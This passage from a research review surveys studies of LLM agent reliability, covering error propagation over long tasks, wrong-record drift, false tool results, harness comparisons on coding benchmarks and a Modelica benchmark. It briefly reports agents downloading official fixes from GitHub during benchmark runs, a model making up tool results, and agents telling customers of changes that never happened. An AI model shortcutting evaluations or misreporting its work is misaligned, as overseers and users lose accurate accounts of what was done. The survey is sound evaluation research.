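Sinha and colleagues define turn accuracy by whether each update is correct given the previous answer. If the previous answer was mistakenly 61 and the model has to add −64, a reply of −3 counts as correct because the model inherited the mistake but added correctly, while a reply of −13 is a new mistake. They hypothesize that a model makes more new mistakes when its history already contains some, an effect they call self-conditioning.

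Without planted errors, all but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models performed almost perfectly over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

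To separate self-conditioning from the effect of a long input, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the input lowered their accuracy. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell for the large models too, so greater size had largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns but not self-conditioning.

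Reasoning before answering did fix the problem in Qwen3 models trained to do so by reinforcement learning, which kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was false. Prompting alone was not enough, since Gemma3 models prompted to work step by step still got worse as the planted errors increased. Asking models to check the previous total had mixed results, partly because the checking used up input space and introduced its own arithmetic errors.

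The scoring complicates these results. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they presumably added up the words again and replied −7 in cases like the one above. By the stated definition, −7 is wrong because it does not follow from 61. Yet these models' scores held up, so the scoring probably accepted the true total in that test. If it did so for the other models too, some of their decline may come from inherited errors rather than new mistakes.

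Either way, the models had the dictionary, the words and the procedure in their input and still lost track of the total. Access to correct information is therefore not sufficient for a long task, even an easy one. This supports the premise that a model does not automatically use the facts in its input, but the models had more trouble with keeping track of the total than with reading. Most of them would have scored nearly full marks on a question-answering test about the dictionary. An agent could likewise score well on questions about a manual and still be unable to keep track of a design it is changing.

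The scores are now out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 with thinking could already add more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without step-by-step reasoning could add no more than six.

### Inherited values and fresh mistakes

Later experiments separate the two ways an error can spread. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a 400-step ledger in which every answer included a count of the records so far. Without planted errors, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept correctly adding one to a false count, so the error was entirely inherited.

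When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. A harness could similarly give an agent the current state of a design at every step, if it can obtain the true state. But in another test, a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in all 20 runs.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, worked in the other direction and removed errors from the history. Their models made chains of tool calls in which each call used the number returned by the last one, and whether that number was odd or even determined the next tool. They scored every step once with a corrected history, giving an accuracy $p_t$, and once with the model's own history, giving $g_t$. The share of accuracy lost to earlier mistakes is then

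$$L_t = 1 - \frac{g_t}{p_t}$$

On six-call chains, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57% with a corrected history and 18% with its own, a relative loss of 69%. The scoring made recovery practically impossible, because the tools used hidden constants and the model had no way to work out the expected numbers after one wrong call. Trying to correct itself would not have raised its score, so the loss does not show that the model is bad at recovering from errors.

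Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored the same answers by whether each call followed correctly from the number the model actually had. By this measure, accuracy after an error was about 15% lower than before one for Llama-3.1-8B, and 32% lower for ALLaM-2-7B, another small model. Most of the original loss came from carrying the earlier error forward, and a smaller part came from new mistakes. The stronger models mostly made too few errors for the test to reveal much about them. Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, made none in 298 steps with its own history, so the test doesn't show how it would cope with one.

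Stronger models can also do worse when the conversation history contains errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They report performance drops of 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding. For the coding test, they chose 50 problems that each model had already failed once and compared a fresh attempt with one made with a failed solution in the context. The models often repeated the failed solution, and across the tests performance generally fell further when the same mistake appeared more often.

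The ZhuLong agent that kept passing an ordinary list to Aether's deletion function was in a similar position, with a growing record of its own failed scripts. However, that agent received error messages, while Nam and colleagues' models received no correction. Still, after repeated failures, starting again with a clean history may sometimes work better than trying again in the same one.

Training can also reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues added synthetic mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning for small open models. The resulting models did 43% to 60% better with bad histories than models trained the same way without the mistakes. Li and colleagues' use of irrelevant passages in retrieval training is similar, in that a model learns to handle bad input by practicing on it.

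Other recent work shows that a model can carry exact information through a long run. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code. Each computation needed 196 dependent tool calls, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers between them. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. Under the $p^t$ formula, this success rate would require about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a code, although these include runs that stopped early and abandoned development runs as well as runs that looped.

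Success collapsed when the harness did not keep the model's reasoning in its input between calls, and moving the identical text into the model's visible replies did not help. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, thinking models did well with their earlier reasoning removed, probably because they could redo the sum from the list of words, whereas redoing 100 calls' worth of MD5 at every step is impractical. Pai and Xian planted no errors in the model's history, so their result shows that a model can avoid mistakes over a long run, but not that it can recover from them. In the failed runs, a wrongly carried number corrupted everything after it.

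### Choosing a record and staying with it

An agent often has to find something once and then act on it several times. A layout agent, for example, must find the right cell and keep editing that cell. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, by Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), tests this with 200 office workflows and eight models, from small ones to Claude Opus 4.5. In one workflow, the agent must find the Northwind Global account, add a note to it, change its renewal date and email its owner. The system also contains a Northwind Labs account with a different owner.

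Suresh Babu and Indukuri call the error binding drift if the agent starts with the right record, Northwind Global, and later changes the renewal date of Northwind Labs. They call it propagation if the agent starts with Northwind Labs and keeps using it. They count drift only in workflows that began with the right record and propagation only in those that began with the wrong one, so a remedy's effect on each error can be seen separately.

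Agents drifted in 18% of the workflows they had started correctly. In runs with at least three scored actions, the share of actions on the wrong record rose from 3% for the first two actions to 28% for the third. An "entity lock" eliminated drift by having the harness store the first record the agent chose and supply it at every later step.

The team then planted a wrong start by adding to the history an earlier turn that identified the wrong record. Where there was a lock, they set it to that record too. The table covers 1,280 runs for each remedy.

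| Remedy | Actions on the wrong record | Unnecessary questions to the user | Workflows fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Re-check by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Re-check by a small, cheap model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The lock keeps the agent on the record it chose first, which prevents later slips if the choice was right but also stops the agent from correcting a wrong one. Without the lock, agents often corrected themselves because the request still named the right record. With Claude Opus 4.5, the lock raised the number of wrong actions from 52 to 442. It did the most harm in workflows like the Northwind one, where a wrong account also leads to the wrong owner.

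As Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge, the design almost guarantees the direction of this result, because a lock set to the wrong record is very unlikely to help. The size of the effect is more informative, although instructing the agents not to switch records silently may have exaggerated it.

The figures allow a rough estimate of when a lock is worth having. After a wrong start, it adds about 1.4 wrong actions per workflow. After a right start, it prevents drift in 18% of workflows. If each of those would have contained one wrong action, the lock breaks even when the agent's first choice is wrong about 11% of the time:

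$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 1.44} \approx 0.11$$

In earlier single-action tests, the same researchers found that agents chose the wrong record 24% to 26% of the time. A lock would do more harm than good at that error rate, but first choices in the workflows studied here were usually more accurate. Storing an agent's decisions therefore makes long tasks more reliable only if the agent reads the initial request and the records well enough.

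The re-checking model receives the original request and the list of records but not the agent's history, so the planted mistake cannot influence it. Re-checking cut wrong actions by 79%. But the share of fully correct workflows fell slightly and unnecessary questions nearly tripled, which suggests that much of the improvement came from agents stopping to ask. An engineer would probably prefer a question to a change in the wrong cell, but an agent that asks this often is not carrying out long tasks on its own.

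### False tool results and later evidence

Tool feedback should give an agent a chance to notice a false belief. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call just before the call ran. An agent that asked for the weather in London might receive the weather in Manchester. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model, for 1,085 pairs in all.

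The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that agents had completed correctly without the change, they failed 286 with it. In 157 of those, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The models are old, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to o3-mini, and the harness itself caused many failures, so the difference between the paired runs is more useful than either error rate.

The size of that difference depended heavily on the scoring. Gurram's main measure was a program that checked the calls and values against the correct ones. When a panel of three language models graded the same pairs, the estimated damage shrank from 22 percentage points to 2.5. The graders had only a description of each task, not the correct answer, and they marked most answers wrong in both conditions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely ran a tool and often made up the results, which is the only reason it appeared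 robust to the planted errors.

Thinking did not protect the reasoning model o3-mini, whose error rate rose from 23% to 57% on a set of only 35 tasks. This does not contradict the running-sum result, because a thinking model can recompute a sum from words still in its input but cannot work out London's weather from Manchester's. It has to detect that the data is for the wrong city and make another call.

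*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4, in a simulated shop and airline. It planted an error in a task only after the same model had completed that task without one. One test moved a passenger's return flight to a date before the outbound flight. The same record still showed the outbound date, so the agent could see the contradiction. In all 149 runs, the agent treated the false date as true.

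In another test, closer to engineering work, the airline's system falsely reported that it had changed a booking, much as a layout script can run without errors and leave the layout unchanged. An agent could discover this by rereading the booking. The table sorts the 141 runs by when the agent did so.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
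|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents that read the booking in time usually avoided the error. Of the 27 that saw it late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end, but by then they had already told the customer that the flight was changed. Of the 17 that had seen the evidence and relied on the report anyway, 14 still stood by it at the end.

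The rows alone do not prove that checking prevents the error, because more careful agents may both check more and reason better. He and colleagues therefore also varied a cue in the interface that led agents to reread the booking. In 115 matched pairs of runs, removing the cue cut the number of runs in which the agent reread the booking from 61 to 18, and in none of those 18 did it do so in time. The number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

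In the three-state model, the chance of repair is the chance $v$ that feedback exposes the error times the chance $u$ that the model then uses that feedback correctly. These runs give rough estimates of both for a single error. Agents saw the unchanged booking in time in 57 of 141 runs, so $v$ is about 40%. They used what they saw in 40 of those 57 runs, so $u$ is about 70%. The product, 28%, is the share of runs that avoided the error.

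Every agent had a tool for reading the booking, so the low value of $v$ was not entirely the harness's fault. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking in time in all 29 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main model in the EDA-scripting experiment, ran here with thinking switched off and did not read it in any of its 30 runs. Whether feedback reaches an agent therefore depends partly on the model's tendency to check, which cannot be measured by a test that gives the model the document.

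## Comparisons of harnesses with the model held fixed

In an airline test by He and colleagues, removing one cue from the interface made agents much less likely to reread a booking. The software around a model can therefore affect how well the model uses feedback. To measure the effect of a whole harness, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in two or more harnesses and compare the scores. The comparison alone doesn't show which part of a harness caused a difference. These experiments are relevant to the premise that a harness can't fully make up for a model that misreads, and to the rival view that stronger models need less of a harness.

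### How these comparisons can mislead

An agent often passes a task on one run and fails it on the next, so two harnesses can differ by several points through chance alone. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation by repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in three harnesses on software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and keeps the whole history in the model's input. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, give the model long instructions, and shorten the history when it gets long.

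On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical change of harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical rerun. A change of model altered 26%. The table shows how many of these tasks each of three models passed in each run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

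No harness was best for every model. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by about 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on 445 easier tasks. With 45 tasks, a single run of each harness has only about a 50% chance of detecting a real difference of 13 points. With 445 tasks, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is about 80%, but some published gains from new harnesses are smaller than 5 points.

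Unequal limits can also look like a difference in design. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. The limit on the length of a single response probably caused the gap. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased its passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be due to chance.

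A model may also do better in the harness in which its developer trained it. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Claude Opus 5.5 showed little sign of this problem, since it did about as well in the two outside harnesses as in Anthropic's own. Scores can also depend on how completely a harness is connected to the benchmark. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Internet access can also spoil a comparison. In early runs with web access, agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the network.

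Some gaps between harnesses are much too large to be due to chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a shortened SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. These results are compatible with those of Liu and Han, who compared three mature coding tools. A poorly suited harness can greatly lower a good model's score even if the choice among well-suited ones matters little.

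### Routine repairs and open-ended work

Liu and Han's tasks were mostly repairs with a known kind of solution. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Model*, varied the kind of work as well as the model. They ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Pro, where an agent repairs a reported problem, usually by changing a few files (300 tasks).
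- ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves (70 tasks).
- GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing code repository for a given job (54 tasks).

For routine repair, the best-known figures come from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness scored 13.60 points more than mini-SWE-agent, but with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet it scored only 5.47 points more. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands also removed a smaller share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, about 16% with the stronger model compared with 29% with the weaker one. A third harness on the leaderboard showed a much smaller drop in this share, from 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

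The team's own runs are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro narrowed from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. If reruns vary as much here as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, each lead has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance could easily produce the narrowing. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest only slightly, the middle ones more and the strongest hardly at all. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't make use of an elaborate harness and that a very strong one can solve most of the same tasks without it.

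The pattern was different on open-ended work. On ProgramBench, only the newest model in each family did consistently better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with a middle-ranking DeepSeek model and the second-strongest Qwen model. The contrast is clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score with OpenCode rose from 33.7% to 34.3% on repairs (two tasks in 300) and from 45.14 to 52.48 on the full ProgramBench.

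One explanation, which Hu and colleagues consider possible, is that developers have trained recent models heavily on software repair. If so, the rival view is right about tasks that models have been trained on, and elaborate harnesses will remain useful longest for unfamiliar tasks. Scripting an obscure chip-design program is probably unfamiliar, but Hu and colleagues tested only software engineering.

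### Testing one part at a time

The team built NanoHarness to find out which parts of a harness help. It extends mini-SWE-agent with parts that an experimenter can switch on separately. They tested it with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table gives the changes from plain mini-SWE-agent.

| Part added | Score, Qwen (points) | Score, DeepSeek (points) | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
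|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The file tools let the model read part of a file, write a file, make a local edit or find files by name, all of which it could already do with ordinary commands. They gave it no new source of facts, so the gain came from making these actions more convenient.

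A subagent is a separate model session that starts with an empty history, does one piece of work in the shared files and returns a report. The task-specific subagents studied the original program's behavior, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission. General subagents, with roles such as requirements analysis, architecture design and test writing, lowered both models' scores. Both kinds greatly increased the number of tool calls, so extra activity can't explain why only the task-specific subagents helped. Their reports may have helped because they produced or checked evidence about the original program. Hu and colleagues suggest that the general subagents added coordination work and produced documents that didn't match the task's detailed requirements.

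Written plans helped a little. Instructions that the model could load when needed helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. The full harness gained less than the sum of the separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents, partly because it also included the two harmful parts. The team did not test the full harness without compression, which might have done better.

### What compression removes from the context state

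Context compression shortens the model's input in stages. NanoHarness first moves large tool outputs into files and leaves only a path and a short preview in the input. If the history is still too long, the harness cuts or condenses older messages but keeps the latest 20. If that isn't enough, a model writes a summary.

Suppose that at step 12 an agent runs the original program on a damaged file and sees the exact error message. By step 60, the context state may contain only a note that the program "reports an error". If the agent now has to write the code for that case, it must open the saved output, run the original again, or guess the wording from parametric knowledge. If it guesses, a test that compares the two messages will fail. The failure happens because the harness removed the detail before the model needed it, not because the model misread the message.

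Hu and colleagues think this kind of loss explains the lower scores, which is plausible for tasks with so many exact requirements. But compression also shortened the runs, by 41% for Qwen and 62% for DeepSeek. The average input per step fell from about 38,000 to 29,000 tokens for Qwen and from about 71,000 to 43,000 for DeepSeek. Total input fell by much more, so much of the saving came from agents stopping sooner. They may have stopped because unfinished requirements were no longer in their context, but an agent that does less work would probably score lower anyway. Comparing runs of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

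Moving large outputs into files is a more likely cause of the damage than the summary stage. The team set the history limit at 350,000 tokens, far above the average input, so the summary stage probably ran rarely.

Compressing the history is still useful when a run would otherwise end because the context window is full. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent exhausted the context window in 11 of 45 attempts, while the two harnesses that shorten the history lost at most one attempt that way. However, most of those 11 attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses. These results and Mittal's finding that a shortened history made success fall faster suggest that a builder should keep the full history while it fits and compress it only when it doesn't.

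Collecting more feedback doesn't guarantee a better result. One ProgramBench task was to rebuild jq, a command-line tool for processing structured data. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times to see how it behaved, yet its own version passed only 24.68% of the tests. In the full NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68.17%. Hu and colleagues describe the agent in mini-SWE-agent as checking many small details while missing the program's main functions. On calcurse, a calendar program, the same model had the opposite problem in mini-SWE-agent. It ran the original only three times and passed 61.74% of the tests, compared with 45 runs and 75.18% in NanoHarness.

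These two cases show that the number of observations is a poor measure of grounding. An agent has to choose observations that cover what it is about to build. The cases were selected, and both compare the plain harness with the full one, so they don't show which part of the full harness helped.

### Adding a reviewer

Some harnesses use a second model session to check the work and catch misreadings. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a harness with a planner, workers and a reviewer. The reviewer compares the finished work with the user's original request, so it doesn't have to rely on the plan or on a worker's report that the work is finished. It can also request a repair.

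In one task, an agent had to recover text from G-code, the movement instructions for a 3D printer. The worker wrote a capital Z where the letter was lowercase. The reviewer redrew the printer's path from the original file, noticed the mistake and asked for that one character to be changed. The corrected answer passed the official test. In a database task, the reviewer reread the source and found that two columns contained text instead of integers, even though the printed results matched.

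In a third task, the reviewer's keyboard and restart tests disturbed a working Windows virtual machine that a worker had set up. The worker sent to repair it made the screen match a reference image again but reported that the interface was still stuck. The official checks passed anyway, so the benchmark counted the task as a success even though the harness had broken the system. In chip design, a check that changes which cell is open could do similar harm, and a builder might avoid this by testing a copy.

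The harness's benefits were uneven. On 53 clinical questions, it raised the average score by 19.89 points with Anthropic's Fable 5 as the main worker, but the median change was −1.46. Five questions accounted for 12.83 points of the average gain, and the cost per question rose from \$0.29 to \$2.13. With Opus, the harness lowered the average by 1.06 points. On 74 software repairs, it raised Fable 5's success rate from 81.1% to 82.4%, or one more task. Joshi and colleagues changed planning, instructions and review together, so these results don't measure the value of review alone.

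### Adding tools, skills and agents

Builders often add to a harness after an agent is deployed. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether such additions make an agent fail at tasks it could already do. They started with the capabilities tasks need most often and added rarer ones in stages. At each stage, they gave the agent the new tasks and repeated the old ones. The model and the old tasks did not change, and everything needed for the old tasks remained available.

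The researchers separately tested adding tools, skills (written procedures that an agent can look up) and specialist agents that a lead agent can call on. Performance on earlier tasks fell in all three tests. The worst relative declines were 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more agents. The last figure is less certain than it looks, because the agent passed only about one task in twenty on that benchmark, so a few lost tasks could account for much of the decline.

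In the specialist-agent runs on a set of business tasks, Ke and colleagues found that the lead agent had often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before. Relatively few of its calls went to new, irrelevant specialists. Delegation changed much more on tasks the agent had previously passed but now failed than on tasks it still passed, though some of the newly failed tasks would probably have failed on a plain rerun too.

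On the business tasks, however, an agent passed more often with the full catalog of tools (30.2%) than with only the tools listed as necessary for each task (26.0%). It also used nearly three times as many tokens with the full catalog. The extra tools may have given it other ways to find facts or check its work.

The skills test is the most relevant to the use of documents. Agents based on GPT-5 opened almost none of the procedures, or skills, available to them. Even when the harness offered only relevant skills, Codex with GPT-5.5 used 82% of them and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 used 15%. These results support the premise that supplying a document doesn't ensure its use, although the gap between the two agents can't be attributed to the model alone because their harnesses also differ. Rewriting GPT-5's instructions based on earlier attempts raised its use of skills to 31%, so a harness can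 increase how much a model reads.

### Harnesses that improve automatically

Several teams now use an agent to rewrite the harness from records of failed runs. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on 89 command-line tasks, but tested the new harness on the same tasks used to tune it. The system also predicted only about 11% of the tasks that its changes would break. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence because it tuned the harness on 50 repair tasks and tested it on 450 others. Its method, which forbids changes that mention particular tasks, among other measures, raised GPT-5.4 from 51.6% to 60.4% on the unseen tasks, while Lin's method reached 54.7%. The same harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, only from 70.2% to 73.6%. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts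 the harness to each new task using records of similar ones. It scored 0.806 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.722 for the best fixed harness, although not every comparison used the same model. These methods let a builder correct recurring failures without retraining the model, but the gains on unseen tasks are moderate.

### How far a harness can replace a better reader

A better harness can sometimes make up for using a model that is one generation older. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands, slightly above Claude 4 Sonnet's 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Larger gaps between models are harder to close by changing the harness. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved at most 15 of the 45 hard tasks in any harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36. Guo and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% to 76.8% when Claude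 Opus 4.5 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These gaps fit the premise that a harness can't fully make up for a weaker model, but they don't show how much of the weakness is misreading. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gives a narrower test, measuring how often four models followed a bank's conduct policy in 156 cases. Qwen3.8-flash-next was correct in 82.1% of cases when it could reach the policy only by searching, and in 93.6% with a harness that included a reviewer. It was the least compliant of the four models with search only and the most compliant with the reviewer harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well in every harness. The evidence that the models respond differently to harnesses is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

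If the result holds up, a harness can largely make up for a model's trouble with searching, at least on short cases with written rules. Misreading is harder for a harness to fix. It can arrange a second reading, as in the G-code task, but a model still has to do it. A program can sometimes check the result without a model, for example by comparing column types, but only if someone knows in advance what to check. The premise is therefore sound as a limit on what harnesses can do, though they can still help a good deal within that limit.

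The best evidence that stronger models need less support comes from routine coding. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 of the 45 hard repairs with only a command line. Its predecessor, Opus 5, stayed within one task of its usual score when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its command line, or replaced Claude Code with a version from a year earlier.

Other evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Under a lenient pass mark, stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses, and the correlation between a model's average score and its variation was −0.73. The correlation was +0.16 when only full credit counted as a pass. Strong models may vary less on the lenient measure only because their scores are close to the maximum. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes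 a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the harness, but the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions.

Even the simplest harness in these comparisons runs the model's commands and returns their output, so none of the results shows that a strong model can do without tool feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 7.7 points on EDA scripting when it could run code but not see what happened. On work they have practiced, strong models seem able to do without special editing tools and detailed guidance. But the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models that Hu and colleagues tested on ProgramBench still gained 7 to 9 points from a full product harness.

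## Benchmarks of agents on engineering work

Most of the harness comparisons used software repair, where tests check the result. Engineering programs often return slower feedback that reveals less about whether the work is correct. For example, a simulator can finish normally on a model with the wrong physics. Several recent benchmarks therefore score whether an agent's work runs separately from whether it is correct. On these benchmarks, agents produce work that runs far more often than work that is correct.

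### Physical system models

Modelica is a language for describing machines, circuits, buildings and other physical systems with equations. In a Modelica equation, `x = y + z` defines a relation among three quantities, and the software determines which of them to solve for. In most programming languages, the same line is an instruction to add `y` and `z` and store the result in `x`.

This makes it easy to write a model that runs but is wrong. Suppose an agent models a water tank with cross-section $A$ and water level $h$. The correct equation is

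$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

If the agent writes a plus sign before $q_{\text{out}}$, the model still has as many equations as unknowns, so the software can solve it and the simulation finishes without an error. But in the simulation, opening the drain makes the tank fill faster. The agent will notice the mistake only if it checks the water level and knows how it should change.

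*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, August 2026) introduced the Modelica Agent Workflow Benchmark, a set of 232 tasks, and Pufibara, a harness built for this kind of work. Wang ran Pufibara and Claude Code with the same two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents could edit files, check Modelica models and run simulations, and had 15 minutes for each task. The last two columns show how many tasks Pufibara and Claude Code passed, in that order.

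| Kind of task | Tasks | What a pass requires | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty model | 132 | The model keeps its interface, passes Modelica's checks and simulates | 130, 124 | 131, 125 |
| Build a model from a specification | 50 | The model also has the required structure and behavior | 35, 27 | 32, 26 |
| Tune a model's parameters | 50 | Permitted values give the required response | 37, 34 | 39, 36 |
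| All | 232 | | 202, 185 | 202, 187 |

At best, Pufibara passed 202 of 232 tasks (87%). However, more than half of the benchmark's tasks are repair tasks, which have no separate test of behavior. On the 100 tasks that do test behavior, Pufibara passed 72 with DeepSeek and 71 with Sonnet, while Claude Code passed 61 and 62.

### Tying evidence to one version of a design

Pufibara records which version of a model produced each simulation result. Without this record, an agent might simulate one version, see that the pressure settles in time, change a valve to fix something else, and submit the new version as if the old result still applied. Mistakes in the context state can therefore arise even when the agent reads every result correctly, because a later change to the model can make an earlier result misleading.

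The agent first turns the specification into a list of requirements, which Wang calls engineering invariants. Each entry names the variables to watch, the scenarios to simulate and the condition that the results must meet. A piece of evidence then has six parts:

$$e = \langle i, c, s, O, Y, a \rangle$$

Here $i$ is the requirement, $c$ the version of the model, $s$ the scenario, $O$ the variables that the agent inspected, $Y$ the results and $a$ the agent's judgment of them. In the valve example, the change creates a new version $c$. The old pressure result stays in the history, but the requirement reopens and stays open until the agent simulates the new version. The agent should submit only when results from the current version cover every requirement in every scenario and meet every condition.

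The harness doesn't check the agent's judgment $a$, so if the agent misreads a pressure curve, Pufibara records the misreading under the correct version. It protects against stale evidence but relies on the model to interpret fresh evidence correctly.

Submitting is a separate action, after which the agent can make no more changes. A program outside the harness then evaluates the submitted version. The agent has seen the specification and the public constraints, but not the evaluator's settings or any private scenarios. An agent that could see them might adjust a model until it passed those scenarios without getting the physics right. Wang also tested the evaluators for the building and tuning tasks, requiring them to pass known correct answers and fail models that ran but behaved wrongly.

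The drawback of keeping the criteria private is that agents don't get the feedback that would best expose a mistake. An agent that fails one of these tasks may never have run a simulation that revealed the problem, although it could have designed one from the specification. Failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misused its feedback.

### What Pufibara's lead consists of

The harnesses differed most clearly on the 38 hardest model-building tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Code submitted a model that ran but behaved wrongly on 21 of them, and Pufibara did so on 4. Yet Pufibara passed only six more of the 50 model-building tasks than Claude Code. On roughly 11 tasks, Pufibara therefore seems to have failed in a different way, such as with a model that would not simulate or a run that ended without a submission. A pass rate counts these failures the same as a wrong model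 that looks finished, although an engineer would usually prefer them.

Each harness attempted each task only once. If reruns varied as much here as on Liu and Han's hardest repair tasks, chance would typically produce a difference of five or six tasks, so leads of 17 and 15 are probably real. Pufibara also used about a fifth as many tokens. But Wang designed both the harness and the benchmark and has kept most of Pufibara's code and the full set of tasks private, so nobody else can easily repeat the comparison. Wang also didn't test Pufibara with only the version tracking switched off, so we don't know how much of the lead came from it.

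### Tuning a chip design flow from tool reports

The layout of a digital chip depends on hundreds of settings, such as how densely to pack the components. Engineers often choose them with an optimizer that tries many combinations. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an agent that works with OpenROAD's scripts for turning a circuit description into a finished layout.

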